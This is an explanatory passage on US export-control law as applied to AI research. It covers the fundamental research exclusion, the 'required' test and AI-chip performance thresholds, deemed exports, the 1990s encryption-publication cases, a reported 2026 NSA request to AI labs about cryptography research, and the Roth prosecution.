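**A company that publishes a paper but withholds the training recipe.** An AI company announces a new model with a technical paper. The paper describes the model's general design and test results but leaves out the training recipe, including the data mixture, the order of the training stages and the fixes engineers made when training went wrong.

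The published paper is not subject to the EAR, and neither was the final draft after the company cleared it for publication. Before clearance, the draft was probably subject to the EAR, because a company that reviews papers for commercial secrets can decide to withhold the results. The recipe remains subject to the EAR because the company keeps it proprietary.

This matters most in conversation. At a conference, one of the company's researchers can explain anything in the paper to a foreign colleague, but publishing the paper doesn't exclude everything the researcher knows about the model. If the colleague asks how the team kept training stable, and the answer is part of the unpublished recipe, answering may release technology that is subject to the EAR.

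A company pays a university group to study how to train models across several data centres. The contract lets the group publish "with the sponsor's written consent", which the sponsor may refuse for commercial reasons.

The results are not excluded, even if everyone expects the sponsor to approve publication. The researchers accepted a proprietary restriction when they signed the contract, so the work does not meet the definition of fundamental research. The contract also rebuts the university presumption. If the sponsor later gives up its veto, or clears a paper without conditions, the results it releases can qualify from that point. If those results needed a licence, the change would not cover the previous year in which a foreign student had been receiving them.

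The university could have avoided the problem with a clause that gave the sponsor a short period to file patents and remove its own confidential information, but no right to block publication of the group's findings. The sponsor could not have kept the findings secret, but the group could have discussed them with its foreign members throughout.

Suppose a chip company gives a university group unpublished design data for its next AI processor. The group must keep the data confidential but may publish the software techniques it develops. The company can review the group's papers only to check that they do not reveal its data.

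Here the exclusion covers the results but not the chip data. A Chinese student can work on the software techniques, but the company may need a licence before the student sees the design data. BIS describes a similar case, in which a company shares proprietary information with a university group that includes a Chinese researcher. If the agreement lets the university publish the information freely, the EAR do not apply to the transfer. If it bans publication, the company must find out whether it needs a licence before it sends anything. BIS advises the company to classify the information and discuss the nationality of the people who will have access to it.

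The group may struggle to keep the two apart. If a technique works because of an unpublished feature of the chip, it may be impossible to explain without describing that feature. The group would have to leave that part out of the paper, and could not treat it as an excluded result just because the rest of the work was open.

### How mistakes happen and come to light

The easiest mistake is to decide that a project is fundamental because of its subject or because a university runs it, without reading the contract. Berkeley Lab tells its researchers that the exclusion applies only if they have not agreed to let a sponsor or the government approve publication, or to limit the team by citizenship. This is stricter than BIS's treatment of government controls, but it is a useful warning that an ordinary-looking clause can matter.

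A researcher can also lose the exclusion after the university has negotiated a contract that preserves it. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns that steps an investigator takes regarding foreign nationals to meet a sponsor's requirements can destroy the exclusion and expose both the investigator and the university to penalties. Others in the laboratory may not notice the change, so foreign students may keep attending meetings that now need an export review.

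Such errors often come to light because universities report them. BIS's *Compliance Note* (2024) reviews ten years of voluntary disclosures from academic institutions. At least nine involved unauthorised releases of controlled technology to foreign employees or students, in fields such as electronics, telecommunications and aerospace. Four of the cases involved Iranian nationals. BIS attributes many of these cases to universities' misunderstanding of the rules on releases to foreign nationals, and to weak internal controls and training. At least a dozen other disclosures involved unauthorised exports of chemicals, microorganisms or toxins, which the exclusion would not have covered even if the research was open.

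These numbers are small for ten years of American university research, but they do not show that mistakes are rare. They include only violations that a university noticed and chose to report, so a mistake caused by a veto clause that nobody read would probably not be counted. BIS also does not say in how many cases someone had wrongly relied on the fundamental research exclusion.

The exclusion removes research results from the EAR but does not release researchers from the terms of a grant or contract. For example, Hsiao (2026), in *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*, reports that the National Science Foundation plans, from fiscal 2027, to bar the researchers it funds from collaborating with organisations on US restricted-party lists. A group whose results are outside the EAR could still break that condition by working with a listed Chinese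 laboratory.

### Openness decides, and danger does not

Section 734.8 has no equivalent of the Corson panel's criteria on military uses and Soviet gains. If two laboratories produce the same result, the exclusion can cover one and not the other because only one is free to publish it.

BIS applies the exclusion this way even when it sees a risk. In one of its examples, a professor wants to tell a visiting Chinese expert about unpublished work on engineered ceramics and composite materials. BIS answers that the professor probably does not need a licence if the research is fundamental, but should probably assume that someone will later debrief the visitor about "anything of potential military value". BIS treats the Marburg virus project the same way, without asking whether the findings could help someone misuse the virus.

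The government can take danger into account in other ways, by classifying information, writing restrictions into a research contract, or making an exception for a particular subject, as it did with the firearm files. But a privately funded AI company that discovers an alarming new training method will usually face none of these. It can take the method outside the EAR by posting it online. If it instead keeps the method secret because it thinks publication would be dangerous, the method stays subject to the EAR, and the company has to check whether it needs a licence before telling its own foreign engineers.

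## Checking whether information counts as controlled technology

An AI company that keeps a training method secret cannot use the exclusions for published and fundamental research, so it has to check whether an entry on the Commerce Control List covers the method. Usually none does, because a few defined terms each exclude some information from control.

The introduction to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* explains how to spot defined terms. Double quotation marks indicate a term that BIS defines elsewhere in the regulations or in the entry itself, and single quotation marks indicate a definition specific to one entry. Some defined terms have no quotation marks, so a careful reader also checks unmarked words against the definitions.

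### "Technology", "development", "production" and "use"

BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, run, maintain, repair or refurbish an item. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a remark over lunch or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. A chip company's customer list may be secret and valuable to a rival, but it isn't technology because nobody needs it to build the chip. In 2016 BIS also excluded non-proprietary system descriptions from the EAR, such as a general account of what a chip's main parts do.

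A technology entry rarely covers every activity in the definition. Most name one or more of these three:

- "Development" covers all stages before serial production, including design research, design concepts, prototypes and pilot production schemes.
- "Production" covers all production stages, such as product engineering, manufacture, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance.
- "Use" covers operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

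"Development" is the broadest of these for researchers. It includes design research, so early work on a listed chip can be controlled years before anyone makes one. Modifying an existing design also creates a new item, so engineers who improve an unlisted chip have to check the new version separately.

BIS's definition of "use" lists six activities joined by "and", so BIS treats information as "use" technology only if it covers all six. Instructions for operating a machine therefore do not qualify on their own. A control-list entry can name operation or repair separately, but then it covers only the activities it names.

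### The General Technology Note and "required"

The list also has a general rule for its technology entries, the General Technology Note in BIS's *General Technology and Software Notes*. Under the note, BIS controls technology "required" for the development, production or use of listed items, according to the provisions in each category.

The most important word in the note is "required", which covers only the portion of technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding" the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions. Information can therefore be necessary for making a listed product without being "required" in this sense.

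In an example from BIS, product X is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer using technologies A, B and C can reach only 399 MHz, but adding D and E lets it reach 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are "required", even though the manufacturer needs all five to make the faster product. It can therefore share A, B and C without the licence that D and E may need.

D and E remain controlled even if the manufacturer also uses them in a slower product, because under the note, "required" technology stays controlled when it also applies to a product with a lower level of control. Otherwise an exporter could send the know-how for the faster product abroad and say it was for the 300 MHz model.

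The note also describes a licence exception called TSU, which generally lets a company give customers the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair a product. It applies when the company exports the product under a licence or the product is eligible for a licence exception. TSU does not cover development or production technology.

### Calculating a chip's performance

To apply the "required" test to an AI chip, an exporter first needs to know the controlled performance level. The relevant entry is 3A090, which measures chips by "total processing performance", or TPP:

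TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can theoretically perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chip makers usually count this as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

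Nvidia's H200 is a data-centre chip widely used for AI. Nvidia advertises a peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure relies on a shortcut for data with many zeros. The entry uses the speed for ordinary data, which is half as high, or 1,979 trillion:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the chip is half as fast, but its TPP is the same. At 64 bits, which scientists use for precise simulations, it performs about 67 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is only 4,288.

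The thresholds date from October 2023, when BIS replaced the entry's original criteria with simpler paragraphs .a and .b, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains. Some of the thresholds also use "performance density", which is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so they also cover smaller chips that a buyer could combine to do the work of a large one.

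| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H200's TPP is more than three times the threshold at which paragraph .a covers a chip regardless of its density. The density rows do not apply to chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so a gaming chip is covered only if its TPP reaches 4,800.

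A chip can be on the control list and still be approved for export. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a January 2026 rule, moved exports of the H200 and equivalent chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under certain conditions. The exporter still needs a licence. BIS describes the change as covering the semiconductors themselves, so a company should not assume that it also covers their design files.

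None of the November 2026 rule changes that BIS summarises in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) alters the chip thresholds. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule now requires a licence for listed chips for data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (about 758 H200s) to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. This figure is easy to confuse with the chip thresholds, but it concerns how much computing power a customer gets and does not affect whether a chip or its design is on the list.

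The rule also now requires a licence to send listed AI chips and the related software and technology to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient qualifies as part of a US-headquartered company. A chip designer who could email a controlled file to a Malaysian firm without a licence in October may therefore need one now, although the file's classification has not changed.

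### Which design documents are "required"

The technology entry that goes with 3A090 is 3E001. It covers technology for the "development" or "production" of these chips, but not for their "use". Suppose the company that designs a chip like the H200 wants to sort its confidential documents. It might reach these answers:

| Document | "Required"? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit design of the units that multiply matrices | Yes | These units perform most of the operations that TPP counts |
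| Clock and power design that lets the units run at full speed | Probably | With a slower clock the chip would have a lower TPP |
| Design of the connection to memory | Doubtful | TPP is a theoretical peak and ignores how fast data arrives |
| Standard procedure for finding faulty solder joints | No | The company uses the same procedure for chips far below the threshold |
| Operating manual | Not under 3E001 | The entry does not cover "use" |

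The H200 has the same TPP as its predecessor, the H100, and its main advantage is larger and faster memory. This matters a lot in practice because the multiplying units often have to wait for data. But on a strict reading, the know-how that makes the H200 better than the H100 is not responsible for its controlled performance. BIS has partly dealt with this by adding high-bandwidth memory to 3A090 as an item in its own right, so technology for making the memory is now tied to its own listed item. The design of the processor's side of the memory connection is harder to classify.

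Some of the other answers would change if the facts were different. If the solder test were a new procedure that chips of this size could not work without, the company would find it harder to call it general engineering. The "required" test depends on what the information contributes to the result, so a document's title or the department that wrote it is weak evidence.

### A cheaper way to train a model

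Suppose an AI company writes an internal paper on a method for training a language model with a quarter of the usual computing power. The company will not publish the paper, so neither exclusion applies.

The paper probably counts as "technology" because it contains information for developing a model, and a model includes software, which is an item under the EAR. But the list controls technology only if an entry covers it, and no entry covers general-purpose language models or their training. BIS created an entry for certain model weights in January 2025, never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. A paper about a model built to perform a listed function, such as breaking encryption, might be controlled.

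The company trains its models on H200s, so it could also check the paper against the chip entry. But nobody needs the paper to design or manufacture an H200. The chip has a TPP of 15,832 whether it runs the old method or the new one, so the paper is not responsible for any part of its controlled performance. At most, the paper explains how to use a chip more effectively, and 3E001 does not cover "use".

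The paper is therefore EAR99. The company can send it to most of the world without a licence, but must still check for embargoed countries, restricted recipients and prohibited uses. If an appendix described a change to the chip's multiplying units that raised their peak speed, the company would have to classify that appendix separately.

This result is odd if the chip controls are meant to limit what a rival can train. The method lets a laboratory in China with 1,000 H200s do training that would otherwise take 4,000. An exporter would need a licence to ship the laboratory another 3,000 chips, but the control list would not stop anyone from emailing it the paper. Scher argues that algorithmic progress would continue if governments controlled only computing power, and that argument applies fully here.

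BIS did not have to decide that training methods are harmless, because the list contains no item that the method is "required" for. Someone who wanted to control the paper would first have to add an item to the list, such as a kind of model or training run, and define it by a measurable property.

### Where the "required" test works

The test's best feature is that it ties knowledge to a measurable result, so an official does not have to decide whether research is important, dangerous or ahead of its time. For the H200, two people who disagree about AI policy can read the same data sheet, do one multiplication and agree that the chip is on the list. They may still disagree about whether particular documents are controlled, but they know what result the documents would have to make possible.

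The test also leaves most engineering information uncontrolled. A rule that covered all information used to make a listed chip would include ordinary wiring, project plans and much of what an engineer learned as a student. Under the "required" test, the company can share the equivalent of technologies A, B and C with a foreign supplier and concentrate its precautions on D and E. Companies can also apply the test before they start a project, since they usually know their performance target.

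All this depends on BIS measuring the right thing. An older measure on the list, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. An AI chip gets most of its speed from operations on numbers with far fewer bits, so its score can be unremarkable. TPP corrects for this but still doesn't measure memory.

A public threshold also lets companies design products that fall below it. The first version of 3A090, in October 2022, applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at speeds above a certain level. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China with slower connections and the same processing power. BIS dropped connection speed from the entry a year later.

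### Disputes over which portion is responsible

In BIS's 400 MHz example, everyone can see which technologies take the product over the line. Real products are often less tidy.

Suppose a gaming chip has 64 identical cores that each contribute 80 TPP. The total is 5,120, so the chip is on the list. If the maker switches off five cores, the total falls to 4,720 and the chip is no longer listed. The core design is responsible for the performance of both versions, but only the number of cores separates the listed chip from the unlisted one. Under the General Technology Note, "required" technology stays controlled even if it is also used in the unlisted chip, but the note does not settle whether the core design is "required".

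Manufacturing processes raise a similar problem. Nvidia's older A100, made with a less advanced process than the H200, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. One argument is that the newer process is not "required", because a chip maker can reach the threshold without it. The counterargument is that the definition includes "exceeding" the controlled level, and the H200 could not reach its TPP of 15,832 with the older process. I expect BIS to prefer the second argument, but its example does not cover a case where two different processes can both reach the threshold.

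Machine learning would make these disputes worse because its progress often comes from many small improvements. Suppose a rule controlled any training system at least 1.5 times as efficient as a reference system, and a laboratory combined ten independent improvements of 5 per cent each. Together they would make the system about 1.63 times as efficient. Any nine of them would still make it about 1.55 times as efficient, so the laboratory could argue that no single improvement was needed to reach the threshold, and all ten could look like general engineering.

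General-purpose knowledge can be controlled because "required" technology may be shared by different products. A technique that is useful in hundreds of harmless products can still be controlled because of what it does in one listed product, which the technique's owner may not know about.

In 2015 BIS proposed a definition of "peculiarly responsible" and asked the public whether it would work, but the 2016 rule did not define the phrase. The best explanation is now in a note to the definition of "specially designed", which uses the same phrase. The note compares a garage door opener with equipment for setting off explosives. Both send a signal, and someone could perhaps use the opener to trigger a charge, but it lacks the range and advanced encoding that the explosives equipment needs. BIS looks for properties with a "direct and proximate causal relationship" to the controlled function, one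 that is "central or special". This explanation helps less with ten improvements of 5 per cent each than with a garage door opener.

The test is also much broader when an entry sets no numerical performance level. BIS's example is an entry for aircraft "specially designed for a military use". The controlled characteristic is the military use itself, so any technology peculiar to making the aircraft suitable for that use is "required", "regardless of significance". Even a small detail can be controlled if only military aircraft have it. An AI rule that listed "advanced" models without saying how to measure them would be broad in the same way, and would lose the test's main advantage.

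### When sharing counts as a release

If a list entry covers the information, the next step is to check whether anyone has exported it or is about to. Sending it abroad is an export, and releasing it to a foreign person within the United States is a deemed export.

Inspection or a spoken or written exchange counts as a release only if it actually reveals controlled technology or source code. In its 2016 rule, BIS explained that a foreign visitor who sees a machine briefly does not necessarily learn how to develop or produce it. Theoretical access is not a release either. If a foreign employee's account could open the folder with the chip's circuit designs, but the employee has never opened it and nobody has described the contents, no release has taken place.

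A company would be unwise to rely on that for long. Someone who provides a password, knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release, needs the same authorisation they would need to provide the technology itself. The person who uses the password to obtain the technology causes the release, and can be liable even without knowing that the technology was controlled. BIS applies the same reasoning to hackers, so a company does not release its files merely by storing them in a database that is later hacked.

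Knowledge in an engineer's head can also count as controlled technology. An American engineer working abroad who reveals controlled technology they learned at home has made a release. But BIS generally does not control services as such. Apart from certain restrictions, including those on weapons work, the engineer can solve a foreign client's problem without a licence as long as they do not transfer a controlled item or reveal controlled technology.

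### Foreign employees

For a deemed export, only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency matters, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Permanent residency abroad is harder to establish, because countries define it differently and an employer may not know how to check. When commenters raised this difficulty in 2016, BIS agreed it was a valid concern but said the issue was too complex to resolve in that rule.

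A deemed export does not always need a licence, even when emailing the same technology to the employee's country would. For instance, the new licence requirement in BIS's October 2022 controls on advanced chips did not apply to deemed exports. An employer has to check the licence requirement for the particular technology as well as the employee's nationality.

Companies abroad face a similar rule when they share US technology with employees from other countries. Suppose a French company has permission to receive a controlled design and wants to show it to a German engineer in Paris. It does not need another licence if the engineer is a regular, permanent employee and a national only of countries in a group of close US military allies, and US law does not bar the engineer from receiving the design. For employees from outside that group, other conditions may apply, including a year's employment,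 screening and record-keeping. Commenters asked BIS to drop or reduce these conditions, but it kept them to lower the risk of diversion.

### Source code and object code

The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, although sending either version abroad is still an export.

The distinction makes sense if the aim is to control what people learn. A programmer can read source code, see how a method works and use it in another program, while object code mostly lets them run the program they were given. BIS has taken a similar view of software on US servers. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS has long held that foreign users can run such software remotely without this counting as an export if they receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The November 2026 rule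 narrows that position for data centres.

The company with the cheaper training method can still generally show its source code to its foreign staff without a licence. The code reveals the method as fully as the paper does, and letting a foreign engineer read it is a release in the ordinary sense of the word, but the code is EAR99 for the same reason as the paper.

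## Cases that tested the freedom to publish

Encryption source code has its own entry on the control list, unlike the code for training a model. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to post it on the internet, even when people could export the same code in a printed book without one. Three Americans sued, and their cases produced the main US rulings on whether export law can restrain scientific publication. The dispute began two decades earlier, with academic papers.

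### The NSA and the university cryptographers

Until the 1970s, most serious cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, took place inside governments. In the United States, it took place at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Then researchers at Stanford and MIT published methods of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key.

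In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the professional society for electrical engineers. He warned that its members might break the arms-export rules (ITAR) if they published or presented cryptography papers without a licence. Meyer wrote as a private member, and the NSA denied having asked him to. Because of the letter, the Stanford professor Martin Hellman himself presented the work of two of his graduate students at an IEEE symposium that October, as the university's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend. The letter also led the inventors of the RSA cipher, at MIT, to stop mailing copies of their paper for several months.

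This dispute was over the first question in the procedure, whether the rules covered the information at all. The ITAR exempted information in the public domain, but a new result is not in the public domain until someone publishes it. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House science adviser that the ITAR were unconstitutional insofar as they required private researchers to get a licence before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. This advice did not bind any court.

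The same year, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with the problem by reading the rules narrowly in *United States v. Edler Industries*. The company had sent missile-related manufacturing know-how to France. The court held that the rules covered only technical data significantly and directly related to specific items on the US Munitions List. If the data also had peaceful uses, the rules applied only when the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended a prohibited use. Most mathematics papers would be safe under that reading.

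The government could also restrict publication through patent law, by placing a secrecy order on a patent application. Such an order forbids the inventor to disclose the invention, regardless of who funded the research. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for a cipher device. His university protested, and the government withdrew the order within months. In 1987 the government issued another for an identification method by Adi Shamir and two colleagues in Israel, who had already presented the work at conferences. It soon withdrew that order too.

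### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wanted to see papers before they were published. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group of cryptographers, mathematicians and lawyers. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their manuscripts to the NSA. The agency could ask for changes and explain why, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements, but the author would make the final decision. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that the NSA had not shown that open research was doing harm.

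Many authors took part, and the NSA seldom objected. The arrangement may have lasted partly because it required so little. Authors faced no penalty for refusing to take part and had no legal duty to make requested changes, so nobody had grounds to go to court.

However, an employer can be easier to persuade than an author. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher who had been one of Hellman's two students. Xerox agreed, but copies had already gone to outside readers. John Gilmore, a programmer and civil-liberties activist, obtained one and posted it online. The government took no action against him.

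### The same code in a book and on a disk

By the 1990s cryptographers could publish papers with little trouble, but publishing software was harder. In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department replied that the book was in the public domain. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same code. The department answered that the disk was a defence article and needed a licence, even though anyone abroad could buy the book and type in the code.

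Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal district court in Washington ruled against him. Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List. He assumed that the First Amendment covered the source code. But he thought the government was regulating what the code could do on a computer, not trying to suppress its ideas, so he applied a fairly lenient test, which the rule passed.

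The ruling had little chance to become a precedent. President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, and the appeals court sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules. The government relaxed those rules in 2000, before a court ruled on the merits again.

After the move to Commerce, the 2001 text of the EAR still excluded printed encryption source code but covered the same code on a disk or CD-ROM. Posting controlled encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach also counted as an export, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions. For some products, these included checking whether a request came from a foreign government's internet address and making each recipient acknowledge the export controls. By 2001, an exception covered much freely available source code. In 1997,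 before that exception existed, supporters of the email encryption program PGP printed its source code in a set of books, exported the books legally and scanned them in Europe.

### Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote a cipher called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it together with the source code. The State Department told him that he needed a licence. It conceded that the paper itself did not need one, but only after he sued in 1995.

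The district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. She then held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before speaking. US courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech. After the move to Commerce, she reached the same conclusion about the EAR.

In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one. The majority relied on safeguards the Supreme Court had required in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. A censor must decide quickly, the speaker must be able to get a prompt ruling from a judge, and the censor must go to court and justify the ban. The encryption rules failed on each point. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, applications sent to the President had no deadline,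 and applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal. The dissenting judge thought that encryption source code was mainly a tool for scrambling data, and that exporting it was more conduct than speech.

This opinion is no longer law because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case with a larger group of judges. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein challenged the revised rules too, but in 2003 Judge Patel dismissed the case after the government gave assurances that it would not enforce them against his research. She left him free to return to court if the government made a concrete threat of enforcement.

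Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but would need a licence to export an electronic version if it contained listed software. The district court sided with the government in 1998, reasoning that such code mainly performs a function. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not decide whether the licence requirement was constitutional. The rules had just changed, so it sent the case back to the district court, which never issued a major ruling on the new rules.

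*Junger* is therefore the only one of the three cases with an appellate holding that still stands, and the holding is narrow. Source code is speech, but the government may regulate what the code does if it can show that the harm is real and that the rule addresses it. This leaves room for limits on publishing code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for decrypting DVDs.

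All three disputes were about code. By the end the government accepted that the authors could publish the accompanying papers and books, so no judge had to decide whether it could have stopped them. The courts also had no reason to consider model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. A programmer can learn a method by reading source code but very little by reading billions of weights, so *Junger*'s reasoning applies much less easily to weights.

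### The rule for published encryption code today

Section 734.7 still treats encryption software differently from other published software. Published source code that falls under the encryption entry, 5D002, is outside the EAR only if it also meets a condition in section 742.15(b). Since 2021, code that uses standard cryptography has met that condition once it is published. For code that uses "non-standard cryptography", meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted, the person publishing it must also email BIS and the NSA a copy of the code or its web address. Compiled object code is outside the EAR if it is publicly available and the matching source code meets the condition.

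A student who writes a program that uses AES, the US government's standard cipher, can post the source code online without telling anyone. If she posts code for a cipher of her own that nobody has described before, she should send the email but does not have to wait for a reply. If she posts a paper that explains the cipher in words and equations, she does not have to send notice, because the special rule applies to software and not to technology.

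This is much less restrictive than the rule Bernstein fought. The government still learns where the code is, but it has given up the power to delay or forbid publication. That power made the old licence requirement a prior restraint.

### How far free speech limits a licence requirement

In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government had sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and it dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information. No appeals court ruled on the injunction. The case shows that a judge may restrain a technical article when Congress has passed a specific law and the potential harm is extreme, but it is weak authority for restraining articles about anything less dangerous.

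A more recent case involved computer files for making guns, the other exception to section 734.7. In *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit refused to let a company post such files while its lawsuit continued. The majority thought the risk to national security outweighed the company's interest in publishing immediately, and declined to decide whether the company would win. The government settled in 2018, a group of states challenged the settlement, and the files are now covered by the special rule in the EAR.

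The First Amendment is therefore a serious obstacle to a licence requirement for publishing papers, though the Supreme Court has never decided how serious. A law that barred a laboratory from explaining a new training method would be harder to defend in court than one that barred it from selling software, and harder still if officials had broad discretion and no deadline. The 1999 *Bernstein* opinion is useful as a list of defects to avoid, though no court has to follow it. Some of those defects remain, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most EAR decisions from the usual procedures for judicial review.

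These limits protect a company that wants to publish. They give much less help to its employees if the company agrees to keep quiet.

### The NSA's request of 2026

According to sources cited in a *New York Times* report of 3 December 2026, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Unpublished discoveries at the companies had raised fears that AI could soon break encryption in common use (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

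Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings did not affect the new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods.

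The statement does not mention a request to pause or say that either company had paused. It defends testing models for this ability and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Other accounts differ on what happened. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked for a pause and that it is unclear whether every company complied. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that Anthropic stopped in October, and OpenAI and Google in November. Democracy Now! (2026) calls the request a directive in *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech*. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA was disputing the reports by 8 December. The companies certainly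 consulted with the government, but the terms of any pause remain uncertain.

The reported request did not rely on the EAR, so none of the four questions in the export procedure was in dispute, and the fundamental research exclusion gave no grounds for refusing it. Classification also fits the case poorly, because classification orders cover information that the government owns, controls or has paid for, and a company's own discovery about prime numbers is ordinarily none of these. The 1982 order that the National Academies reprinted did name cryptology as a subject officials could classify, and it required grantees and contractors to protect any result they thought might need classification while an agency decided.

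The request resembles the voluntary review of 1981 but reaches further. Under that system, an author showed the NSA a paper after finishing the research, whereas in 2026 the agency reportedly wanted the research itself to stop. The companies also have more reason to cooperate than a professor did. VandeHei describes the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models as "like a secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade a private party to suppress someone's speech but may not coerce it into doing so. A company would have to go to court to find out whether the request was coercive, and one that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer not to.

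Wheatley also relays a Reuters report that the NSA was considering formal restrictions under which researchers would need a security clearance to continue and the agency would get a first look at any code-breaking discovery made with AI. Reuters' sources could not say how the NSA would enforce a clearance requirement for theoretical research. Security experts told Reuters that the plan was not feasible. One of them, Christopher Soghoian, said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Part of the problem, the experts said, was that foreign employees would probably have to stop working on discoveries they had made themselves.

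The EAR could still apply while the findings remain secret. Its control list includes tools for breaking encryption and the technology to develop them, so the companies might need a licence, or a licence exception, before explaining an unpublished attack to foreign employees.

### Roth and the Air Force drones

John Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison over research that he shared with his graduate students and took to China. Judge Boyce Martin, who had also written the *Junger* opinion, described the facts in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011).

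In 2004 the US Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company in Knoxville, to develop plasma actuators for small military drones. These devices use electrically charged gas to steer an aircraft. Roth owned part of the company and worked on the project as a consultant. The first phase covered design and the second covered tests. For the second phase, Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the work was subject to export controls. Both the contract and the subcontract barred foreign nationals from the project.

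Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants, one American and one Chinese. Daniel Sherman of the company, a former student of Roth's, objected, and they agreed to divide the work. Truman Bonds, the American, would handle the controlled data at the company, while Xin Dai would work at the university without it. But Dai eventually received the project's weekly reports and worked with the Force Stand, a rig for testing the actuators. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, also had access to the rig several times.

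When Roth proposed that Nourgostar replace Dai, a university administrator sent Roth to the export-control officer, Robin Witherspoon. Roth told her that the project was military but its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data were controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase to China, where he was about to lecture. In May 2006 he took a printed weekly report, a flash drive with other reports, and a laptop holding a proposal for a separate weapons project. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but Roth also had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's address.

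A jury convicted him of one count of conspiracy, fifteen counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and one count of wire fraud. He received 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

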